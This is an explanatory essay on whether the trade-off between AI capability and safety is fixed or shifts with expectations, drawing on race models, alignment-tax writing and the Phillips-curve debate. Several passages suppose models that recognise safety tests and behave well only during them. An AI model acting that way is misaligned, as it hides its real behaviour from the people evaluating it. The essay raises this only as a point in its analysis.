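# Is the Trade-off Between AI Capability and Safety Fixed, or Does It Shift With Expectations About Safety Spending?

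## The trade-off and the question about it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence divide limited computing power ("compute"), staff and time between capability and safety. Capability means what their models can do or how fast the models improve. Safety means steps that lower the harm a model may do, such as extra training, filtering, monitoring, testing, tighter security or a later release. A chip that is running safety tests cannot train a stronger model at the same time, so more of one usually means less of the other. The trade-off curve, which economists call a frontier, is the set of best combinations a developer can reach with given resources, where it can gain on one side only by losing on the other. Most public argument is about which point on the curve a company should choose. A less familiar question is whether the curve itself moves, and in particular whether it moves because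 people change their minds about what safety will cost.

### One lab and its curve

A hypothetical lab has 100 units of compute left after serving its customers, which it splits between safety research and capability research. Capability here means the pace at which its models improve, set at 100 when safety gets no compute. Safety means a low chance that one of its models causes a serious accident in the coming year. That chance is 16 percent with no safety research, and every 10 units of compute given to safety halve it. The pace of improvement is proportional to the square root of the compute given to capability, so the first units moved to safety slow it a little less than later ones.

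*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) also uses a square root. It models a frontier lab (a company that builds some of the most capable models of its time) that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. In that model, halving the capability share cuts the pace to about 71 percent of what it was. Safety knowledge also accumulates month by month, while the danger grows with capability. The example of the invented lab omits both complications, and its figure of 10 units per halving is made up.

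| Chance of a serious accident | Pace on the real curve (10 units per halving) | Pace if a halving takes 5 units | Pace if a halving takes 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8% | 95 | 97 | 89 |
| 4% | 89 | 95 | 77 |
| 2% | 84 | 92 | 63 |
| 1% | 77 | 89 | 45 |

Suppose the lab starts with 10 units of safety compute, which gives it an 8 percent chance of an accident and a pace of 95. A large customer then insists on 4 percent, so the lab doubles its safety compute to 20 units and its pace drops to 89. This is a movement along the curve, because the lab has the same options as before and has only picked another row in the same column.

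The curve itself shifts if, for example, the lab's researchers find a method that halves the accident chance for 5 units instead of 10. The lab can then have a 4 percent chance at its old pace of 95, and every accident chance below the starting 16 percent takes fewer units to reach. The curve can also shift the wrong way. If newer models learned to recognise safety tests and behave well only during them, halving the accident chance might take 20 units, and the right-hand column would show the lab's real options.

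But the right-hand column might also describe a mistake. Suppose planners think a halving takes 20 units when it still takes 10. They expect the step to 4 percent to reduce the pace to 77, so they reject a measure they would gladly have adopted if they had expected 89. Only the believed curve has moved, but an outsider who watched the lab refuse might conclude that safety now requires a larger loss of pace. A fair trial of the measure would reveal the planners' error.

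The safety budget is how much capability, money or time a developer is willing to give up for safety. Suppose the lab would at first sacrifice at most 5 points of pace, and its board then raises the limit to 11. The lab goes to 20 units of its own accord. On an unchanged curve, this looks the same as the case of the insistent customer, though the cause is different. The budget is kept separate from the curve because it describes what the lab is willing to give up, not what is possible. Giving up 11 points of pace reduces the chance of an accident to 4 percent on the real curve, and to 1 percent once the lab has the better method. Someone who learns only that the lab has doubled its safety compute knows very little about which of these events took place.

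### The safety tax

Writers on AI safety usually discuss what a lab gives up for safety as a tax. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *alignment tax* defines it as the additional cost of building an aligned AI system (roughly, one that pursues what its developers and users intend) rather than an unaligned one, and gives "safety tax" as another name. The invented lab's tax is 5 points of pace at an accident chance of 8 percent and 11 points at 4 percent, so a tax figure means little unless the level of safety is also given.

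The idea goes back at least to February 2017, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, expressed it as extra time. He compared a careful project with one that cuts every corner, assuming both had the same ideas and similar computing resources, and expected the careful one to take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. In an April 2020 talk, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the tax to classify the kinds of work the field could do. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic then treated it as something to measure in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by giving a model the same test with and without the safety measure and comparing the scores. They headed the comparison "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", which fits because the safety measure can raise or lower the score. *Training language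 models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), from OpenAI, added the commercial concern that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax.

These writers did not all have the same burden in mind. Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, separated three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: the performance a model loses, the effort and expense of aligning it, and the time this adds before release. A lab could face a large burden of one kind and almost none of another. The invented lab spends compute on safety, which slows it down, but its finished models need not score worse on tests.

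Christiano's talk described two ways to deal with the tax. One is to pay it, by persuading individual developers to bear the cost or helping groups of them bear it together. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that people already know how to align or by making the existing kinds easier to align. His earlier essay *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* explains why neither is enough alone. He thought there was a good chance that society could handle a 10 percent efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems, but that a tenfold gap would probably be too much, because whoever used the unsafe systems would out-earn and outgrow everyone else. On this reasoning, technical work has to reduce the tax to a size that people might agree to pay.

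Developers can sometimes reduce the tax without a new algorithm. Ozzie Gooen suggests in *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026) that they could keep their most expensive safeguards for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. As an invented example, applying a safeguard that makes a task ten times as expensive to one task in a hundred would raise the total bill by 9 percent. This approach depends on developers identifying the right tasks, which they may not be able to do.

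### Better technology or a bigger budget

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) draws a similar distinction from the point of view of someone trying to influence a single developer. Redwood is a nonprofit whose research includes how to safely use AI systems that may not be loyal. According to the paper, better safety technology pushes the curve outward, so the developer gets more safety for the same loss of usefulness. A larger safety budget leaves the curve where it is and makes the developer give up more usefulness. At the extreme, the developer might not train or release a model at all.

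Redwood argues that the division works well when the developer picks the measures that remove the most risk for their cost. A developer that shares the worry about risk but has a rival close behind would do so, and so might one whose valuable safety-minded staff can bargain for particular measures. The division works badly when the pressure comes from regulators, outside assessors or a public with different beliefs about what is dangerous, because the developer then has reason to choose whatever satisfies them. Suppose the invented lab spends 20 units on safety, but half of them go to measures that reassure an audience without reducing risk. The accident chance is then 8 percent at a pace of 89, although the lab's curve allows 4 percent at that pace. To an outside observer, halving the accident chance now seems to take twice as many units, and the observer could easily conclude that the curve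 has shifted when the lab has only wasted half its safety spending.

Another complication, according to Redwood Research, is that a developer's budget can grow with its capability. If each gain in capability is worth less to a developer than the last, a more capable developer will give up more capability for safety. Safety spending can then rise even if the trade-off curve has not moved.

### Three positions

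One position is that the trade-off curve is fixed, at least over the year or two that matters for most plans and rules. To keep the chance of an accident at 4 percent, a lab with the same resources would have to give up as much capability next year as it does now, and any change in its conduct would come from its choices, its budget or its mistakes. Formal models of AI races often start from this assumption. In the model behind *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, for example, rivals divide their spending between safety and performance on terms that are taken as given. A general argument that a trade-off exists should not count as evidence that it is fixed. *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* argues that for almost any agent that reaches a goal safely, some unsafe agent achieves more. That may well be true, but the gap between the two agents could still change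 every month. It would count against a fixed curve if a lab with the same resources clearly had to give up more or less capability than before for the same level of safety.

A more permissive position lets the curve move, but only with technology or capability. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a precise version. Young assumes that a language model holds concepts as directions in a space of *d* dimensions, and defines a tax rate *τ* between 0 and 1 that measures how far the direction for safety lies within the directions for capabilities. At 0, safety costs no capability; at 1, every gain in safety has a price in capability. Leaving out smaller terms,

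*τ* = *τ*₀ + *m*′/*d*.

The term *τ*₀ comes from capabilities that overlap with safety in the data, and making the model larger doesn't remove it. The number *m*′ counts capabilities that overlap with safety only because the space is crowded. With 400 of them, widening the space from 4,000 to 8,000 dimensions cuts their part of the tax from 0.10 to 0.05, although the gain disappears if their number grows as fast as the space. The formula has no term for anyone's expectations.

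Owen Cotton-Barratt's *safety tax functions* (2024) allows the safety tax to follow a less regular path as a technology grows more powerful. It defines the tax as the ratio of safety spending to capability spending, and the ratio needed for safety can vary. For example, fire-resistant materials keep protecting larger buildings at little extra cost, while computer security needs new work as systems change. Cotton-Barratt expects the required ratio to peak around the middle of a technology's development and then settle.

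The last position is that expectations move the curve. A lab that expects a strict rule in two years may build safety tools now and find the rule cheaper to meet when it arrives. Expectations could also make safety more expensive in other ways. Someone who holds that only technology matters can accept that the tools lowered the cost, but would argue that they would have come just as soon if nobody had expected to need them. To attribute a change in cost to expectations, we would need to see expectations change first, and the cost change by more than technical progress would have changed it anyway. If expectations change a lot and the real cost does not, even if people's beliefs about the curve do, that is evidence against the position.

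Redwood Research makes two remarks that come close to this position but don't quite state it. The first is that evidence about which risks are serious improves the trade-off, because a developer can then be cautious where caution is needed and move faster elsewhere. This improvement comes from knowing more about the dangers, so it counts as a change in technology. The second is that a developer's own concern about misaligned AI changes the shape of the trade-off curve somewhat. In that passage, Redwood defines usefulness as whatever the developer's decisions aim at, so a risky release is less useful to a more worried developer, and opinions move the curve by definition. The claim that expectations shift the trade-off is worth testing only if capability and safety are both measured independently of anyone's opinions about them.

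The expectations are those of the lab's managers and staff, managers at rival labs, investors, the public, and the lawmakers who answer to the public. They concern future safety costs, future safety spending, rivals' conduct and coming rules, which are easy to confuse. For example, an investor who expects a lab's safety spending to double may think the curve has shifted, making each halving of the risk more expensive, or she may think the price of each halving is unchanged and a new rule will require twice as many.

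### What depends on the answer

Suppose a regulator considers a rule that caps the accident chance at 4 percent from next year. An analyst measures how much pace the invented lab, now at 8 percent, would lose by complying, and finds that it is about five points. If the curve is fixed, that figure also predicts the effect of the rule. If only technology moves the curve, the analyst also needs a forecast of safety methods, but that forecast doesn't depend on who has heard about the rule. If expectations move the curve, announcing the rule changes the trade-off the analyst measured, so even an accurate measurement could give a wrong prediction. The lab might hurry to develop the method that takes 5 units per halving, and would then lose less than three points in going from 8 to 4 percent. Or it might lose investors or staff and end up with a worse curve than it had.

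Whether expectations shift the trade-off can affect whether a safety target is achievable, as well as how much safety spending it requires. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines a regulator who promises that the monthly chance of catastrophe will not exceed roughly 1 percent and that no advance in capability will arrive more than 12 months late. In the numerical scenario, the final model without safety research would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so the lab has to halve the risk nearly six times. Even with all its compute on safety, that takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. A lab can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, and Gan notes that nobody has measured this productivity in terms of risk. Gan treats it as unknown to the regulator but unaffected by the regulator's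 announcements. If expectations can raise or lower it, announcing the two promises would affect whether any lab could keep them.

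## Models in which the options do not move

The case for fixed options begins with the reasons to expect a trade-off at all. A developer can test a model for longer before release, have people approve its actions, keep it off the internet, or make it follow laws and customs strictly. The developer can adjust each of these measures to favour safety or capability. The first adjustments towards safety may not reduce capability. Some testing even improves it, because a team that never tests its model doesn't know what it has built and will struggle to improve it. Beyond that point, testing takes staff and chips away from training the next model. Similarly, an AI system that is allowed to carry out only plans its overseers understand has to give up any better plan they don't understand.

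Similar reasoning can support the earlier claim that almost any safe agent has a less safe counterpart that achieves more. A safety requirement rules out some options, and an agent with more options can do at least as well as one with fewer. Safety therefore probably reduces capability somewhat, although the reduction might be close to zero for a model too weak to do serious harm.

Formal models of AI races assume that the trade-off between capability and safety is fixed. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that races has a safety level of 0.85 and a country that stops has a level of 1, whatever either country believes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that alignment slows the growth of capability, and concludes that rival powers would then reduce alignment to the lowest level they can manage with. Modellers have a good reason to hold the options fixed, because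 any change in conduct must then come from the competition. The models therefore can't be evidence that real options are fixed, but they do show how much a lab's conduct can change while its options stay the same.

### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race that many later models build on. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is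 as bad as a disaster). The trade-off is fixed because each unit of safety always lowers a team's score by one unit.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. On the other hand, it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now bears an extra risk of *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams settle where the gain equals the cost:

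*s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*).

If *µ* is at least *en*, the teams choose full safety and the chance is zero.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. If it leads the second team by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, because at that level the second team has nothing to gain by taking more risk. The table shows the chance of disaster in three cases, all with *µ* = 1.

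| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

In the last row, two moderately hostile teams are perfectly safe when they don't know where they stand, but face a 42 percent chance of disaster when they do. Each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit in both cases, though an outsider who saw the winner's average safety drop from 1 to 0.58 might think that safety had started to lower the score by more.

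A change in *µ* is the nearest thing to a shift of the curve in this race. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that with a higher *µ*, teams probably sacrifice a smaller part of their score to reach a given level of safety. Armstrong and colleagues think that technology largely determines *µ*, although funders could favour approaches in which risk-taking gains little. The value of *µ* doesn't change during the race.

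Bova and colleagues use the same race to examine a promise by every firm to give away part of any extreme profits from AI. The promise makes losing less bad, so it has the same effect as lower enmity. If *e* is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. If all the firms pledge half of any extreme profits to causes they value half as much as their own profits, effective enmity falls to two-thirds. The leader's safety level then rises to 0.45 without any new safety method.

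Some of this also happens when real people play. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs under fixed rules. In each round, a player could choose Safe development and advance one step, or Unsafe development and advance 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately, but it raised the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied the race. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so (in the fullest analysis, the odds were about 1.8 times as high), and players who fell behind seemed to take more risks. Both results come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran after their planned tests found no effect. The evidence on falling behind is also weak, because the main estimate was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant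 in another.

One of the planned tests compared pairs who faced a setback risk of up to 60 percent with pairs who faced up to 90 percent. The two groups chose Unsafe about equally often. People can evidently act the same way when their options differ, so a lab's steady conduct is weak evidence that its trade-off curve is fixed.

### Safety that gets harder as models improve

Safety can take up more and more of a growing lab's compute even if the terms of the trade-off never change. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, set out the full model behind *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*. A lab buys compute and divides it into *X*ₚ for performance and *X*ₛ for safety. Performance *p* and safety *s* then follow two formulas:

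*p* = *B* · *X*ₚ^*β* and *s* = *A* · *X*ₛ^*α* · *p*^(−*θ*).

Safety, *s*, is the odds that the lab causes no disaster, so *s* = 3 means a 75 percent chance of avoiding one. The constants *A* and *B* measure how productive the two kinds of spending are, and the constants *α* and *β* measure how strongly each responds to more compute. A fifth constant, *θ*, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If *θ* is 1, a 1 percent rise in performance lowers *s* by about 1 percent. Economists call this the elasticity of safety with respect to performance, and Jensen and colleagues treat a high *θ* as a large safety tax.

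Suppose that *α* and *β* are both one half and a lab quadruples its compute for performance, which doubles its performance. To keep the same odds of avoiding disaster, the lab needs the same amount of safety compute as before if *θ* is 0, four times as much if *θ* is 1, and sixteen times as much if *θ* is 2. Even in the last case, a lab with the old amount of compute would still have the old options. But an analyst who compared the lab's accounts before and after might conclude that its options had got worse, so a test of the fixed view has to compare labs with the same resources.

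The value of *θ* also determines whether labs become safer when compute gets more expensive and they buy less of it. If *θ* is above *α*/*β*, which is 1 in this example, the labs give up so much performance that they end up safer despite spending less on safety. If *θ* is lower, they end up less safe. Jensen and colleagues checked this by solving the model numerically at many points but did not prove it. They also acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

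Labs in this model can be wrong about how much compute safety requires. In one set of calculations, the true value of *A* is 10 for both labs, but one of them believes it is higher. That lab thinks safety requires less compute than it does, so it sees less need to spend on it. Its mistaken belief affects the probability of a disaster but doesn't change how much safety each unit of compute provides.

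### When labs slow down

Two models from the autumn of 2026 deal with whether competing labs would slow down so that safety can catch up. In the first, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and a firm's capability is its starting level plus all the progress it has made since. A safety threshold, which can stand for the state of alignment research or for how well institutions have prepared, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0.5, safety advances half as fast as a firm at full speed. The danger depends on *D*, the distance by which the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard, meaning the chance of a disaster per unit of time if none has happened yet, is

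*λ*(*D*) = 0 if *D* ≤ 0, and *λ*(*D*) = *λ*₀ + *φ*(*D*) if *D* > 0.

Here *λ*₀, which may be zero, is the jump in risk at the threshold, and *φ* starts at zero and never falls as the distance grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit rises at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's, with *α* > *β*.

The options in this model are fixed in a looser sense. They do change, because a capability that is dangerous today will be safe once the threshold has passed it, but they change on a timetable that neither the firms' spending nor anyone's beliefs can speed up.

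In the simplest case, the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh call it pacing when both firms keep to the threshold. If both race instead, each firm's profit growth rate rises by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), but both are exposed to the hazard. If the hazard is smaller than that gain, even joint restraint isn't worthwhile. A firm whose rival will race regardless loses (1 − *g*)*α* in profit growth by slowing down and gets no relief from a slower rival, so the hazard has to be larger before slowing down alone is worthwhile. These two cutoffs give three regions, and in the middle one restraint is worthwhile only if it is joint. If the hazard varies with distance, the same cutoffs apply to the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

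| Effective hazard | Which conduct is an equilibrium | Range if *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing; permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold is not | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing; racing everywhere is not | Above 1 |

In the middle region, what a firm does depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm starts on the threshold with a small lead. If it expects the rival to catch up and then keep to the threshold, it slows down until the rival has caught up. If it expects the rival to go on racing, it races too, because racing at once is worth 0.3448 per unit of its current profit and slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396, about 1.5 percent less. The hazard and the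 rate of safety progress are the same in both cases.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose a firm can see its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag, which is three months of full-speed progress if the lag is six months and *g* is 0.5. Where the hazard is high enough for pacing but never reaches the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. Better information about rivals therefore supports restraint in this model, but it makes disaster more likely in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. In both models, information affects only what the competitors choose.

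The second model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), has three labs that each reserve 5 percent of their compute for safety research and divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. It covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up at a constant rate, and a year of accumulation cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A month of delay therefore makes later progress safer, but it also means another month with models that are already dangerous.

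Racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the research share for all three so as to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 percent. The difference lies in how much a month of delay must reduce the total hazard before it is worth accepting. Under the common rule the answer is 0.25 percentage points, because delay only postpones the payoff. For a racing lab it is about 8.3 points:

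- 0.25 points because delay postpones the payoff, as before;
- 0.5 points because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds;
- 7.5 points because an earlier finish improves its chance of winning the commercial prize.

Under the common rule, the labs put 0.06 percent of their compute into capability research. They still finish in under six years because their total compute doubles every six months.

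The contrast between 18 and 69 months rests on inputs that Gan describes as scenario assumptions, so it is not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development. Gan imposed the 50 percent research share and then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the full-speed takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the labs choose 50 percent. Another strong assumption is that safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. A lab's compute grows eightfold during the 18 months, so 5 percent of that compute also grows eightfold, but the lab learns no faster at the end than at the start.

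### Labs can spend a safety gain on speed

Gan also examines what labs would do if safety research became more productive. The table compares the chance of catastrophe if labs kept their research share at 50 percent with the chance if they adjusted it.

| Productivity of safety research | Chance if research stays at 50% | Research share the labs choose | Chance after they adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
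| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% |

The labs cancel between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain by racing faster. With better safety research, each further month of delay removes less danger, so delay is worth less to them. They respond in a similar way when required to devote a larger share of compute to safety. With 25 percent of compute on safety, they raise capability research to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but does not limit speed, to lower the risk without slowing the race.

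These figures may exaggerate the response. A lab that puts 25 percent of its compute into safety and 75 percent into research has none left to serve customers. Labs in the model accept this because their payoffs don't include income from customers, but real labs need that income and might speed up less. A companion paper by Gan considers where extra safety compute might come from. Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite tendency, since faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. The closer the safe speed is to full speed, the less a firm loses by keeping to it. In an invented example with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and a constant hazard of 0.4, only racing is an equilibrium when *g* is 0.5, both racing and pacing are at 0.7, and only pacing is at 0.9.

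In other models, the offset can be complete. Modeling Cooperation, a research group, built an interactive version of a safety-performance trade-off model by Robert Trager and colleagues. In that model, a breakthrough in safety shifts the trade-off curve, so a system with the same performance is safer than before. Firms then use the new method to build riskier systems that perform better, and competition between them can undo the whole gain. In a special case that Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely in practice, total risk rises. The main exception is an industry where further performance is already prohibitively expensive. Firms there gain little by taking more risk, so a safety improvement makes them safer.

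A developer without rivals can also offset a safety gain by building something more capable. Suppose it chooses a capability *C*, other people do an amount *S* of safety work, and the chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−*C*/*S*). The developer values success at *C* and a disaster at 0. Its best choice is *C* = *S*, so the chance of avoiding disaster is 37 percent however much safety work the others do. If life without the technology is worth 1 on the same scale, success is worth *C* + 1 and the developer chooses *C* = *S* − 1. Raising safety work from 2 units to 4 then lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 61 to 47 percent, because the developer raises capability from 1 to 3. A limit on capability reverses the result. If nobody can yet build anything above *C* = 3, going from 4 to 8 units of safety work raises the chance from 47 to 69 percent.

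Offsetting makes it hard to judge the curve from accident risk alone. If the invented lab found the method that needs 5 units per halving instead of 10, it could halve its safety spending, keep its accident chance at 8 percent and raise its pace from 95 to 97. The curve would have shifted in the lab's favour, but the accident risk would be unchanged, and the drop in spending might look like neglect to anyone who tracked only that. If the lab takes a year to respond to a new method, measurements from the first few months will also miss the offset.

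### What would count against fixed options

A lab might drop a safety test after a rival's release, or add one after learning that it is far ahead. In the models above, it could do either without any change in the trade-off between capability and safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Fiercer competition increases that loss and so changes the lab's safety budget, but the testing takes as much compute and time as before. A change in what labs do, or in what they believe about each other, therefore doesn't refute the view that the trade-off is fixed. Evidence against that view has to concern which combinations of capability and safety a lab could achieve, regardless of which one it chooses.

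The most direct evidence of a shift is a change in how much pace a lab with the same resources must give up for the same level of safety. The invented lab's curve would have shifted if it had to give up 5 points of pace for an accident chance of 8 percent this year, and either 3 or 11 points next year. Anyone making this comparison needs to rule out that the newer model has merely learned to recognise the tests.

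The fixed view would also lose support if a lab, with no more resources than before, reached a combination that its old curve ruled out, such as a 4 percent accident chance at a pace of 95. Resources must be held constant because a lab whose compute has doubled could be both safer and faster even if the trade-off had not changed. This test doesn't require repeating an old measurement, but it does require knowing that the lab previously used its compute well. A lab that had wasted half of its safety spending could improve both safety and pace just by stopping the waste.

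The third observation would refute the looser version, in which safety advances on a timetable. Outside assessors could record when labs could first release models of each capability level at an agreed level of risk. If the safe level of capability rose by equal amounts each year and then began to rise twice as fast, Fudenberg and Koh's assumption of a constant *g* would be wrong. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows faster if labs give safety a larger share of their compute, but quadrupling the share makes it grow only 1.5 times as fast. If it grew three times as fast after the same increase, or sped up with no change in the share, the timetable would have changed.

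## How expectations could change the options

Economists once faced a similar question about inflation and unemployment. In the early 1960s, many treated the trade-off between the two as stable. By the end of the decade, leading economists were arguing that it shifts with the inflation people expect, and that a government that tries to exploit the trade-off can leave itself with worse options.

### The Phillips curve

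Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage Rates*, compared British wages and unemployment from 1861 to 1957. When few people are out of work, employers bid wages up quickly. When many are, workers resist cuts, so wages fall only slowly. For the years up to 1913, Phillips fitted the curve

*y* + 0.900 = 9.638 · *x*^(−1.394),

where *y* is the yearly percentage rise in wages and *x* the percentage of workers unemployed. At 2 percent unemployment, wages rise by about 2.8 percent a year, and at 5.5 percent they don't rise at all. If productivity grows by 2 percent a year, prices are stable at a little under 2.5 percent unemployment. Once Phillips allowed wages seven months to respond, the figures for 1950 and for 1953 to 1957 lay almost exactly on the curve he had fitted to data ending in 1913.

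Phillips called his conclusions tentative, but economists widely read his curve as a lasting menu of combinations of inflation and unemployment (Humphrey 1986).

Phillips had given rising prices only a small part in setting wages, mainly in years when import prices jumped. Phelps (1967), in *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time*, and Friedman (1968), in *The Role of Monetary Policy*, gave expected inflation a central one. Firms change wages and prices only now and then, so they have to rely on forecasts, as the Nobel Prize's account of Phelps's work (2006) explains. Workers, for their part, care about what their wages will buy. In its simplest form, the revised curve is

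inflation = expected inflation − *b* × (unemployment − its natural rate).

The natural rate is the level of unemployment at which the buying power of wages grows at a sustainable pace. The number *b* measures how strongly inflation responds when unemployment differs from that level. The table uses invented values, with *b* at 0.5 and a natural rate of 5 percent.

| Expected inflation | Inflation at 3% unemployment | Inflation at 5% unemployment | Inflation at 7% unemployment |
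|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0% | −1% |
| 1% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| 4% | 5% | 4% | 3% |

A government that wants 3 percent unemployment can at first have it with 1 percent inflation. Once people expect 1 percent inflation, keeping unemployment at 3 percent takes 2 percent inflation, then 3, and so on. Friedman concluded that there is always a temporary trade-off but no permanent one. He guessed that the first effects of unexpected inflation last two to five years and that full adjustment takes a couple of decades. In his example, Brazil's government cut inflation from more than 75 percent a year to about 45 percent, and unemployment jumped because wages were still rising at a pace that suited the old rate.

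Expected inflation therefore changes what a government can achieve, as well as what it thinks it can achieve. Whether a permanent trade-off survives depends on how far the curve moves. According to Hall and Sargent (2017), in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, economists soon added expected inflation to the curve, but at first they thought a one-point rise in expected inflation would move the curve by less than one point. If the curve moved by only 0.7 points for each one-point rise, the government in the example could keep unemployment at 3 percent forever, and inflation would settle at about 3.3 percent.

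### Why an accurate estimate can fail

Lucas (1976) generalised the objection in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. An estimated relation between two economic quantities reflects many people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. If the government changes its policy and people notice, they decide differently and the relation changes. A model can therefore forecast very well under the old policy and still be useless for judging a new one.

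One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Companies that expect the credit to disappear will hurry to buy before it does, but earlier estimates had treated it as permanent. Assuming a cost of capital of 14 percent and depreciation of 15 percent a year, Lucas calculated that a credit known to be short-lived could raise investment about seven times as much as a permanent credit of the same size. In a more realistic case, where the credit lasts a year on average and is then absent for five, the ratio is about 4.5. Lucas thought that a better treatment of delays would lower this ratio somewhat.

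The analyst's estimate of the cost of a 4 percent cap on accident risk could become wrong for the same reason once the regulator announced the cap. But Lucas also noted that relations can drift because technology changes, so drift alone doesn't show that expectations caused it.

The analogy with inflation has limits. Phillips had nearly a century of annual figures, while frontier AI is only a few years old and its safeguards change from one model to the next. Friedman could predict that unemployment would return to its natural rate once expectations caught up, although he admitted that nobody could measure that rate accurately and that laws and institutions could change it. By contrast, the safety tax has no known level to which it would return once everyone forecast it correctly. There is also no reason to think that a one-point rise in the expected tax would change the actual tax by one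 point, or even always change it in the same direction.

One can accept that expectations shift the AI trade-off without believing that it has a natural rate to which it returns. *The historical place of the 'Friedman-Phelps' expectations critique* argues that the point about expectations was commonplace well before the late 1960s, and that later debate conflated it with the separate claim that a natural rate exists. The claim that expectations shift the AI trade-off does need a mechanism, and there are at least four candidates.

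### Demand that makes safeguards cheaper

Companies, university groups and nonprofits develop safeguards for others to use. They have to pay for research before anyone adopts the result, so they are more likely to start if they expect many users. If the research succeeds, a lab can get the same protection with less compute. This would shift the real trade-off curve, though it would take time, and some research would fail.

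Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models part of this process. A provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm, and each firm can add training of its own. Accidents cost a firm

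*b*/*N*^*β*

for each unit it produces, where *N* is the effective amount of safety data, *b* measures how costly accidents are (and has nothing to do with the *b* in the inflation formula), and *β* measures how quickly more data reduces them. If *β* is 1 and accidents become four times as costly, a firm that does its own training gathers twice as much data, which halves the accident rate.

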